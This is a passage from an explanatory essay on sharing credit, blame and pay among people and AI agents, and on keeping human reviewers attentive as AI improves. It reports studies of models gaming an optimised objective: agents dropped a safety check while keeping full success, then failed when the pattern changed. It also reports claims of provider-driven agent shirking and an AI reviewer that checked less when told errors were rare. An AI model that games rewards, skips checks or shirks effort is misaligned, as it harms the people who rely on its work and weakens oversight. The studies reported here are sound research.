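| Writes as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turns the participant's notes into a cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

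The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. Its score for writing a complete text was significantly higher when it acted without being asked, which suggests that participants treated the request as part of their own contribution. Some participants also mentioned human effort, or that a person decides what to publish and is responsible for it. One thought that attribution is for determining who gets paid, so a machine doesn't need any.

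These results resemble the findings on blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility for a failure to someone whose teammate was an AI. In the survey, the person working with an AI also kept more of the credit. If both findings hold in real workplaces, working with an AI increases a person's share of both credit and blame.

The survey's participants, however, judged imaginary texts, and the instructions addressed them as "you", which may have encouraged them to favour themselves. Even a human colleague who wrote an equal amount scored slightly below 0. Other people may give the writer less credit than the writer would, as in Ye's example of a journalist who loses standing when colleagues learn that AI helped. A writer who expects this has a reason to hide the AI's help. He and colleagues cite an experiment with postcards in which people were less likely to declare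 an AI's involvement than another person's, even though they did not consider themselves the AI text's authors.

### Activity and output

Participants also gave more credit for content, such as new ideas (average score −1.03), than for changes of form, such as better grammar or structure (−1.94). A count of edits would not show this difference. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, likewise concludes from earlier research that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

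Even a complete record of who wrote each passage can miss important contributions. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that such records start too late, after someone has set the goals. Ye describes research by Kim and colleagues that traces influence on those goals. The research suggests that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on its detailed requirements, and that users do not always notice this.

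Software development shows how far activity and output can diverge. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how much of the new total would not exist without AI.

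| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 | 23% |

A manager who counted lines of code would attribute 94% of the work to AI, while one who counted releases would attribute 23%. Even 23% is more than a fair share, because it gives the AI all the credit for work that required both parties. If the AI could release nothing without a developer, its Shapley value would be half of the increase in releases, or about 12% of all releases.

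Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and prepare releases, so extra code accumulates at those stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A one-stage version of such a model, with equal weights, shows how strong the effect is. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the amount of human review, and both start at 1, output is:

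*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once the code has doubled, a small increase in review adds 16 times as much output as an equal increase in code. Extra work by the party that produces the most activity may therefore add the least to output.

More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. If the company cares only about use, AI's measured contribution is close to zero. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study was not randomised and does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

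The payments company would make the same mistake if it counted the fields each party filled in. The agent fills in every field of 10,000 payments and the reviewer changes 100 of them, so the reviewer would seem to do about 1% of the work.

### When fair credit rewards the wrong choice

A rule for sharing credit can also influence which solution people choose. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a creator who can reach the same result in several ways, such as a programmer who can build a feature on an existing open-source library or write it from scratch. The ways differ in their value to the community. The rule has to divide the value of the chosen solution among everyone involved, and the creator chooses whichever solution earns them the most credit. They examine four conditions:

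- Efficiency: the credit adds up to the value of the chosen solution.
- Nullity: anyone who would add nothing to any of the possible solutions gets nothing.
- Submodularity: overlapping contributions do not earn extra credit when the rule considers them together. This is weaker than additivity, the corresponding axiom of the Shapley value.
- Incentive compatibility: if the creator can contribute to at least one solution, the solution that earns them the most credit is also one of the most valuable.

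They prove that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least two possible solutions. The proof works as follows:

1. Separate the value of the chosen solution from the value of the alternatives.
2. The alternatives produced nothing, so by efficiency the total credit for them is zero. Credit cannot be negative, so each person's credit for them is also zero.
3. The two parts do not overlap. By submodularity, nobody can get more credit when the rule considers both parts together than they would get for the chosen solution alone.
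4. By efficiency, the total credit is the same in both cases, so nobody can get less either. Credit therefore depends only on the chosen solution.
5. By nullity, the creator then gets nothing for choosing a solution that rests entirely on someone else's work, even if it is the best one. The creator earns more from any solution to which they add something, however poor it is.

Suppose a creator can make a solution worth 1 that rests entirely on a colleague's earlier work, or work alone and make one worth 0.05. Under any rule that meets the first three conditions, the creator earns 0 from the first solution and 0.05 from the second. The creator therefore chooses the second, and the community loses 0.95.

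This case is extreme because the creator adds nothing to the better solution. If that solution needed both people's work, the Shapley value would give each of them 0.5, and the creator would prefer it to earning 0.05 alone. But the creator would still choose a solo solution worth 0.6 over it, so a smaller version of the problem remains.

The same thing could happen with an AI agent. Suppose the payments agent proposes comparing every account number with the supplier's last confirmed one, which would prevent 60 wrong payments a month. The reviewer could adopt this proposal or write their own checklist, which would prevent 3. If the company credits only whoever came up with the solution, the reviewer gets no credit for adopting the agent's proposal but gets credit for preventing 3 wrong payments by writing the checklist. A reviewer who wants a bonus will write the checklist, and 57 more wrong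 payments will go out each month. The reviewer could also adopt the agent's idea and present it as their own, which would prevent the errors but make the records wrong about who had the idea.

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a rule can satisfy efficiency, nullity and incentive compatibility if it gives up submodularity. Their example divides the value of the chosen solution equally among everyone who could have contributed to at least one of the possible solutions:

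| Solution | Value | Creator, first three conditions | Colleague, first three conditions | Creator, equal shares | Colleague, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the colleague's work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Made by the creator alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The creator now earns most by choosing the better solution. However, if the creator chooses the inferior one anyway, the colleague gets half the credit for work that nobody used. Equal shares also ignore how much each person contributed. With 100 possible contributors, the creator would get only 0.01 for choosing the better solution, which makes free riding more tempting. Someone also has to decide who could have contributed to solutions that nobody built, and people have an incentive to claim they could have.

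Doron-Arad and Mossel describe another rule that works, which gives more credit to people who could have produced more on their own. In the example, the creator would get about 0.34 for the better solution and 0.02 for the inferior one. They compare the general approach to scientific citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge earlier work without giving each contributor a percentage.

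When the other contributor is an AI agent, the company has a simpler option, because the agent doesn't need a bonus. The company can credit the reviewer with the full value of whichever solution they choose, and separately record whether the agent proposed it. This gives the reviewer a reason to adopt the better proposal, and the company can still use the agent's record when it decides whether to renew the contract. This arrangement is harder if the provider also expects payment for the agent's successes.

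### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, mathematicians and an AI company disagreed publicly about whose ideas were behind a proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. This can happen even if the fluid's initial motion and the outside force on it are smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had announced a similar result 12 hours earlier. They had proved it for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, with a great deal of help from AI models.

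Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had taken up a direction it learned about from their work. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he said almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth outside force in this way. He had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He said OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He also said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

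OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. For Navier–Stokes, it gave different groups of agents different versions of the official problem, including those that allow an outside force. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. But it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

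Neither side devised the general strategy. Buckmaster credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's proof as following a strategy closely related to one that those two and Fan Zheng had suggested. OpenAI's paper cites their work. OpenAI also says the rumour helped prompt its effort. Learning that someone has solved a problem is useful, but it is different from learning how they did it. It is still unclear whether anything in the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI's model find its proof.

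Software has checked OpenAI's proof, but that confirms only that each step follows from the ones before it, not where the ideas came from. Several other kinds of evidence could help to answer the question:

- The prompts would show whether anyone steered the agents towards the pair's method. OpenAI says it offered to show the mathematicians all of them.
- The agents' 2.7 million messages could show when the main idea first appeared and which papers the agents had read. They had access to a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the earlier published work there.
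- Training records could show whether OpenAI used the Codex sessions. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that users of personal accounts can opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.
- Experts could compare the proofs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the approaches appear to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. A close resemblance would not prove copying, because both sides could have developed the same published ideas.

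The training records matter most, because a model could use something it learned in training even if its source never appears in a prompt or message. De-identified data would be harder to trace, but investigators could search it for distinctive passages from the drafts.

OpenAI could also repeat the search with a version of the model not trained on the sessions. If that version found the proof, the sessions were unnecessary, but the original model might still have used them, just as Asha's approval may have released a payment that Ben would have released anyway. If that version failed, it might be a weaker model or have been unlucky. Repeating the search would also be expensive. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science.

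*CreditMap* (Bansal and Gangwani) proposes a log for research with AI that records each contribution and makes later tampering detectable. In 45 research sessions, the log distinguished an average of 6.7 kinds of contribution, compared with 4.7 for CRediT, a standard list of research roles. Such a log could establish what the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge had written by a certain date, but only OpenAI's records can show what went into its model. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

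How this dispute ends could affect what researchers share. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem first, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions. Crediting only whoever finishes first would strengthen the incentive to withhold them. Crediting useful work that the final proof did not use would weaken that incentive, but someone would have to decide which unused work deserves credit, which is the same difficulty that equal shares raise.

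## Setting rewards and penalties when effort is hidden

When pay depends on credit and blame, it affects how carefully people work. Reading an invoice properly takes effort, and the company can count wrong payments but can't see how carefully the reviewer read each invoice. This gives the reviewer an incentive to take too little care, which economists call moral hazard. If only one party's care mattered, the company could give that party the right incentive by making it pay for every loss. When the outcome depends on the care of two or more parties, no way of dividing the gains and losses among them gives everyone the right incentive.

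### Holmström's theorem

The proof comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982). Suppose Asha and Ben run a payment-checking business and share everything it earns. Asha puts in effort *a*₁ and Ben *a*₂, and the business earns *a*₁ + *a*₂. An effort of *a* costs the person who makes it *a*²/2, measured in money. Neither can see how hard the other works.

An extra unit of effort always adds 1 to earnings, while its cost rises with the effort already made and reaches 1 when *a* = 1. The pair do best if each chooses an effort of 1. They then earn 2, their efforts cost 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1. But if they split the earnings equally, each gets only half of what their own extra effort adds, so each stops at ½. Unequal shares make things worse:

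| | Asha's effort | Ben's effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Asha gets 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Asha gets 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Asha gets 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Production is separable in this example, so the problem arises only because nobody can see who contributed what.

In general, a member works efficiently only if their pay rises by 1 when their effort adds 1 to output. For all *n* members to work efficiently, total pay would have to rise by *n*. But if the members share exactly what the team produces, a condition called budget balance, total pay rises by only 1.

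Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this short argument covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule could also have jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. A longer argument covers every rule:

1. Suppose everyone is working efficiently and output then falls slightly short.
2. Nobody can tell who caused the shortfall. To deter all the members, the rule must cut each one's pay by at least the effort that member would have saved by causing it.
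3. At the efficient level, a member who causes a small shortfall saves effort worth nearly as much as the shortfall itself.
4. Total pay must therefore fall by nearly *n* times the shortfall.
5. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly the shortfall, so no rule can work for two or more members.

If Asha cuts her effort from 1 to 0.9, for example, she saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. The rule has to cut her pay by at least that much, and Ben's too, because he could have caused the same shortfall. The two cuts total at least 0.19, but the business has lost only 0.10.

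### Group bonuses

Efficient effort becomes possible if the members don't have to receive everything they produce. Suppose an outsider owns the business and pays Asha and Ben 0.8 each if it earns at least 2, and nothing otherwise. If Ben's effort is 1, Asha gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by matching it, and at best 0 by doing less. The same is true for Ben. Efficient effort is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their own effort alone. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.4.

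This outsider only has to look at the total output, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's supervisor had to watch people work. Holmström concluded that running such schemes is an essential role for a firm's owner and gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

However, it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing. If Asha expects Ben to do nothing, she would need an effort of 2 to reach the target alone. That would cost her 2 and earn her a bonus of 0.8, so she does nothing either. Unequal efforts can also be an equilibrium, such as 1.2 from Asha and 0.8 from Ben. The contract doesn't determine which equilibrium the pair will reach.

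Laboratory evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. *Productivity under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) found that target-based schemes did worse than schemes that rewarded groups for their performance relative to others. A group's performance also depended on its history, including the scheme it had worked under before. A payments team used to shirking might keep shirking even after the company announced a bonus.

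*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes another difficulty, which is that the outsider gains when the business earns slightly less. The outsider keeps 0.4 when the business earns 2, but keeps everything when it earns 1.9. The outsider could secretly offer Asha 0.9 to work slightly less, and both would gain at Ben's expense.

Rasmusen also shows that the theorem depends on its assumption that people care only about their average pay, not about risk. Suppose Asha and Ben split the earnings equally if they reach 2, but otherwise toss a coin. The loser pays the winner 4, and the winner also keeps the earnings, so the budget balances whether or not they reach 2. If Asha cuts her effort to 0.9, she swaps a certain 1 for an even chance of losing 4 or gaining 5.9. Her average pay falls by only 0.05 and she saves 0.095 in effort, so she will shirk if she doesn't mind risk. If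 she dislikes risk enough, she will work properly.

In larger teams, a "scapegoat" contract punishes one random member after a shortfall, while a "massacre" contract punishes all but one. Rasmusen proves that the massacre contract works whenever any other balanced contract does. But other equilibria can exist, and the punishments have to be large. An employee may be unable to pay such a fine, and the risk of one would hardly affect a large AI provider.

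These contracts also assume that effort alone determines output. In the payments case, an average of 20 wrong payments would go out each month even when the agent and the reviewer both met their standards. If the bonus required 20 or fewer, they would miss it by chance in about 44% of months. Raising the limit to 30 would reduce that to about 1%, but the reviewer could then let the catch rate fall from 80% to 75% and still collect the bonus 86% of the time.

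Even bonuses that get everyone to make an effort may not reflect who contributed most. *Fair Team Contracts*, by Chen, Castiglioni and Li, gives the example of a project worth 1 if it succeeds. Two workers can each make an effort that costs them 0.05. The first worker's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points and the second's by 25. The cheapest contract that gets both to work gives the first 10% of the project's value and the second 20%, because the second needs a larger share to make the effort worthwhile.

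The Shapley value would give the first worker twice as much credit as the second. The three researchers propose a fairness rule under which neither worker would gain by swapping shares and then reconsidering their effort. In this example, the rule raises the first worker's share only to about 13%. A company that bases bonuses on contribution will sometimes overpay one worker and fail to motivate another.

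### When one member is an AI agent

Holmström's theorem requires at least two members who choose their effort in their own interest, and an AI agent may not choose its effort that way. Suppose an agent replaces Ben, always supplies an effort of 1 and costs a fixed 0.5 to run. Asha pays the 0.5 and keeps the rest, which makes her the residual claimant. Each extra unit of effort now earns her the full 1, so she chooses an effort of 1. The surplus is 1 again, the budget balances, and no one has to monitor effort. This is an inference from the theorem, not a tested result about AI agents.

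The drawback is that the human bears all the risk. Suppose each wrong payment costs the company 100, and the company raises the reviewer's salary but deducts 100 for each wrong payment. If both parties met their standards, the deductions would average 2,000 a month, but chance alone could easily make them 1,100 or 2,900. If an update doubled the agent's error rate, the average would double to 4,000, even though the reviewer was working just as well. The reviewer would be in the moral crumple zone and would bear the financial loss as well as the blame. A single very large wrong payment could ruin them.

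A self-employed bookkeeper who pays a fixed subscription for an AI agent already works on roughly these terms. A weaker incentive is probably better for an employee, because the company can absorb a bad month much more easily than the employee can.

The inference also fails if somebody behind the agent has their own interests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that agents may take on their providers' financial interests, through deliberate design or training. A provider that charges by the token (a unit of text) earns more from wordy answers. One that charges a subscription saves money by providing lower quality, and the customer often can't see which model was used.

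Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite, as preliminary evidence of shirking, a decline in how well Anthropic's Claude Code handled complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as driven by the provider's profit motive. But the changes were also meant to make the tool respond faster, which users want, so the evidence is weak.

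If the provider does choose how much care to take, the payments company again has two strategic parties, the reviewer and the provider. To give both the full incentive, it has to charge each of them 100 for a wrong payment that costs it 100. The company then makes a profit of 100 on every mistake and has less reason to give the reviewer enough time. It could instead send both penalties to a charity and bear its own loss, so that each of the three parties loses 100. But together they would lose 300 for each wrong payment that came to light, which gives them a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

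A better solution is to measure the provider's work separately. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a customer wanted answers from GPT-4o but couldn't see whether the provider had used a cheaper model. An answer's length was free to check but a weak sign of quality. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for those that compared well with an answer from another advanced model. This left the customer 14% better off than a contract based on length alone. The models are now old, so the amounts mean little, but inspecting only some answers could still save money.

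The payments company can base the provider's fee on the agent's error rate, which its records of drafts, corrections and later complaints show. The theorem then no longer applies to the provider, because the provider's pay doesn't depend on the joint result. This requires honest record-keeping, though, and the reviewer's corrections now affect what the provider earns.

### Where to put an agent in a team

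Workers who see each other's effort can also give one another a reason to work. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, model a team whose members work one after another, and each can see whether the previous one made an effort. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds and pays wages only if it does. To get everyone to work at the lowest cost, the manager sets each wage just high enough that a worker makes an effort if the previous one did, and shirks otherwise. The first worker then has a good reason to work, because shirking would make everyone else shirk too. The last worker needs the highest wage, because no one comes afterwards who would shirk in response.

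The manager also has one AI agent that can do any of the jobs. It always makes an effort, and running it costs the same as a worker's effort. But it doesn't react when the previous worker shirks, so it breaks the chain. The workers know how likely the manager is to use the agent in each position, but not where it is working today.

The table applies the formulas from Cheng and colleagues to a team of three in which each member who shirks halves the chance of success. Costs are multiples of the cost of one worker's effort.

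| Who does the work | Total cost to the manager |
|---|---|
| Three people | 4.48 |
| Agent always replaces the first worker | 4.33 |
| Agent always replaces the middle worker | 5.00 |
| Agent always replaces the last worker | 4.33 |
| Agent replaces the first worker 45% of the time and the last worker 55% | 4.27 |
| Agent always replaces the last worker, and shirks if the previous worker did | 3.48 |

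Replacing the middle worker with an AI agent costs more than using no AI, because the third worker then sees only the agent's effort and the first worker can shirk without leading anyone else to shirk. Switching the agent randomly between the first and last positions works better than a fixed position, because the remaining workers can't be sure who comes after them. The agent still makes shirking less likely to spread, so under this plan the first worker's wage rises from 1.14 to 1.33 and the middle worker's from 1.33 to 1.63. The last worker's wage stays at 2, but the agent takes over more than half of that worker's shifts. When the first worker's effort makes an especially large difference, the manager does best by leaving the agent idle part of the time, because workers who are certain that an agent is working somewhere in the team have less to fear from shirking.

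In the last row, a less diligent agent is more valuable, which seems odd. The agent never has to shirk, because the threat of it keeps the others working. Few companies would want an agent that spoils a project on purpose. An agent that reported the problem instead would presumably work at least as well, but nobody in the model can report anything.

Suppose the payments agent sits between a clerk who scans the invoices and the reviewer. If the agent guesses at whatever it can't read, the reviewer never learns that the scans are getting worse. If it sends bad scans back, the clerk has a reason to scan carefully. The model assumes that people and agents are equally good at every job, so a company with a much more accurate agent might still want it in the middle.

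### Whether AI agents need incentives

Cheng and colleagues assume that an AI agent never shirks. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant tested how language models behave in a game based on Holmström's theory. Two agents each choose from a list of options with known values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent first either answers an easy question for a reward of its own, or pays to check the other agent's list and posts a warning. Both then choose, and the pair succeeds only if each picks its most valuable safe option.

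An agent gets 0.35 for the easy question, 0.15 for making the right final choice and 0.50 if the pair succeeds. A check costs 0.10. If an agent can choose correctly only after a warning, its total reward is:

| | Partner checks | Partner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

As with the group bonus, there are two equilibria. Both agents do better if both check, but an agent that cares only about its own reward should check only if it thinks its partner is at least 90% likely to do so. In a group of ten, it would have to be almost 99% confident in each of the others.

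To separate the effect of incentives from the agent's guesses about its partner, Malenfant scripted the partner to always check and varied the agent's share of the team reward, *α*. The total team reward was 1, so an agent that checked earned *α*, but it gave up the 0.35 for the easy question and paid *k* for the check. An agent that maximizes its own payoff should therefore check when *α* is greater than 0.35 + *k*. If a check costs 0.10, for example, the agent should check when its share is above 45%.

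Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. The last column compares the predicted share with the share at which the model started checking more than half the time.

| Model | Checked when it lost by checking | Checked when it gained by checking | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.4% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 0.030 |
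| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 99.5% | No switch |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | No switch |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Fable and Muse usually helped at their own cost, and checked more than half the time at every share and price. Opus mixed the two patterns, checking only 14.8% of the time just below the predicted boundary but often checking when the sacrifice was larger.

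The models that helped understood the payoffs, since all five answered at least 99.7% of payoff questions correctly. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that the easy question had a higher payoff, but put the other agent's safety first. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the choice.

Sol and Nemotron may have seemed selfish only because they were following the prompt, which made the agent's own payoff its objective. An employer can change an agent's objective by rewriting its instructions, but it can't get a person to stop caring about their own pay just by telling them to. If the payments agent's instructions reward only speed, the agent has a reason to skip the note saying that an account number is unclear. The company may be able to fix that by changing the instructions, without paying anyone more.

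The models' behaviour also changed with the setting. In the full game, where the partner was another copy of the model, Sol always checked and the pair always succeeded. Fable checked only 26.7% of the time and its pairs never succeeded. When Malenfant raised the price of a check, Sol still checked 70% of the time at 0.30, the price at which checking stops being worthwhile for the pair. A self-interested agent would have stopped at 0.15, even with a partner that always checked. Opus checked 90% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% in groups of ten. Companies should therefore test an agent in their own workflow before assuming that the agent needs no incentive.

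### Success without the check

The company might try to solve this by rewarding agents for the team's success. Malenfant did something similar with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and scores, then rewrites its instructions to score higher. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that made the check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

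Muse had found that the most valuable option in this version of the game was always the unsafe one, so an agent could pick the second most valuable without checking. It could then also collect the reward for the easy question, for a total of 1.00 instead of the 0.55 available to a pair that checked.

Malenfant then changed the pattern but kept the optimised instructions fixed. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on value, and to 0% when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. With Muse's original instructions, team success was 89.1% and 100% in the same two tests, so the optimisation had made the model much worse at handling change.

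For Opus, the method produced three sets of instructions that all reached 100% success. With one set, the agents checked every time and kept succeeding when the pattern changed. With the other two, they almost never checked, and their success rate collapsed when the pattern changed, as Muse's had. Anyone who rewarded results alone would have rewarded all three equally. In the payments case, an agent could learn to rely on the account a supplier used last month, because it is nearly always correct. The agent would do well until suppliers began to change banks or a fraudster sent a convincing invoice.

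Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, rewards the check for what it adds:

1. It builds several versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all.
2. It replays each version with the check and without it.
3. It credits the check only if the agent makes it in every version and, after costs, does better in every version than it could have done without it.
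4. It uses this credit, together with the score in the worst version, to choose between new sets of instructions.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus made the check and succeeded every time under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time but succeeded in only 42.2% of games under the original pattern, compared with 2.9% after the ordinary optimisation. The remaining failures came from errors in passing on or using the warnings.

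CREDIT can also make agents check too much. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, the agents could have succeeded by picking the most valuable option without checking. Opus still paid for a check every time, so each agent earned 0.55 instead of 1.00. Checking every time may be reasonable where the pattern could change without warning, but it would be wasteful for thousands of small, routine payments.

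The payments company could apply the same idea to a test copy of its system. It would give the agent the same invoice twice, once with the supplier's old account in the database and once with a newly confirmed one, to see whether the agent looks up the account before filling it in.

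## Keeping reviewers attentive and checking the monitor

When an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them, because people are worse at noticing rare errors and have less reason to look for them. If the payments agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, for example, a reviewer who reads 10,000 drafts a month will encounter about 20 errors instead of 200.

### Why checking declines as the AI improves

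People tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Experience doesn't remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Comparing an invoice with a draft is a different task from searching a picture, so the miss rates may differ.

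A reviewer who believes the drafts are reliable may also check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up lines in companies' financial statements to find planted errors. When the true error rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%, the model made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. Nine look-ups were enough to catch every planted error, so the understated rate led the model to skip most of the checking the task needed.

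AI can also make careless work easier. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which a reviewer can decline a paper, review it properly, or agree to review it and let an AI do the work. Once the AI is good enough, people who would have declined start to agree and leave the work to it. The journal gets more reviewers, but their average effort falls.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) shows how this affects wages. In the paper's model, careful work always succeeds and costs the worker *c*ᴴ, while careless work costs *c*ᴸ and succeeds with probability *q*. If the firm pays only for success, the worker will choose careful work only if the wage is at least (*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ) / (1 − *q*). Suppose careful work costs 10, careless work costs 8, and careless work succeeds 90% of the time. The wage must then be at least 2 / 0.1 = 20. If AI reduces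 the two costs to 9 and 4, the wage must be at least 5 / 0.1 = 50, even though both kinds of work have become easier. The firm may settle for careless work at low pay, even when careful work would create more value overall.

### The contracting paradox

A related problem is that as an AI becomes more accurate, a company has to pay more to keep people checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

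In their model, the AI gets an item wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the company can't see. (Here *e* is effort, not the agent's error rate.) In the simplest case, the reviewer's catch rate equals *e*, and effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2 per item. Catching half the errors therefore costs 0.125 per item, and catching all of them 0.5.

Suppose the company pays a reward *R* for each payment that goes out correctly. The reviewer's average gain per payment is:

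*R* × [1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2

More effort raises the average reward at a rate of *Rp* and the cost at a rate of *e*, so the reviewer stops adding effort when *e* = *Rp*. A 50% catch rate therefore requires a reward of *R* = 0.5 / *p*.

| Agent's error rate | Reward per correct payment | Average pay with a 50% catch rate | Average pay with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 24.75 | 24.50 |
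| 0.2% | 250 | 249.75 | 249.50 |

In both rows, checking raises the reviewer's pay by only 0.25 per payment. The rest of the pay rewards the reviewer for the agent's accuracy. Random spot checks have the same weakness, because a randomly chosen payment is nearly always correct whether or not the reviewer checked it.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme, where pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct item, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They also find that pay grows without limit as *p* approaches zero under every rule that pays more for more correct items, including monthly targets and comparisons with other reviewers.

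The general result guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, and the proof requires one rule to work at every error rate. For a 50% catch rate in this example, the minimum is ¼ ln(1/*p*), which rises from about 1.0 per payment at a 2% error rate to 1.6 at 0.2%.

A company that knows the agent's error rate can do better still by setting a target. Suppose the rate is 0.2% and the reviewer gets a monthly bonus of about 2,640 if no more than 12 of the 10,000 payments go out wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors will let through 10 on average and earn the bonus in 79% of months, compared with 4% for one who checks nothing. A 50% catch rate is the reviewer's best choice, and the bonus costs the company an average of 0.21 per payment instead of 250.

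However, if an update halved the agent's error rate, the reviewer could collect the same bonus in 79% of months without reading anything. The company would have to keep lowering the target and find out about every wrong payment. Targets also work less well as errors become rarer. If the agent made only one error every five months, the bonus would have to average at least 25,000 a month, because a month without wrong payments would be almost no evidence that the reviewer had checked anything.

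The theorems also assume that the company can't fine the reviewer. A fine of 25 for each wrong payment has the same effect on effort as a reward of 25 for each correct one. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer would pay about 2,500 a month in fines for 100 wrong payments. At 0.2%, the fine would have to be 250, and the reviewer would still pay about 2,500 a month on average, for 10 wrong payments. But the total would vary about three times as much from month to month, and few employees would accept such a contract.

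A company might sensibly decide not to check the agent's work. With the better agent and no reviewer, 20 wrong payments would go out each month, compared with 100 when a reviewer caught half of the old agent's errors. The paradox matters most where one missed error can do great damage, as in medicine. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes that companies may also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

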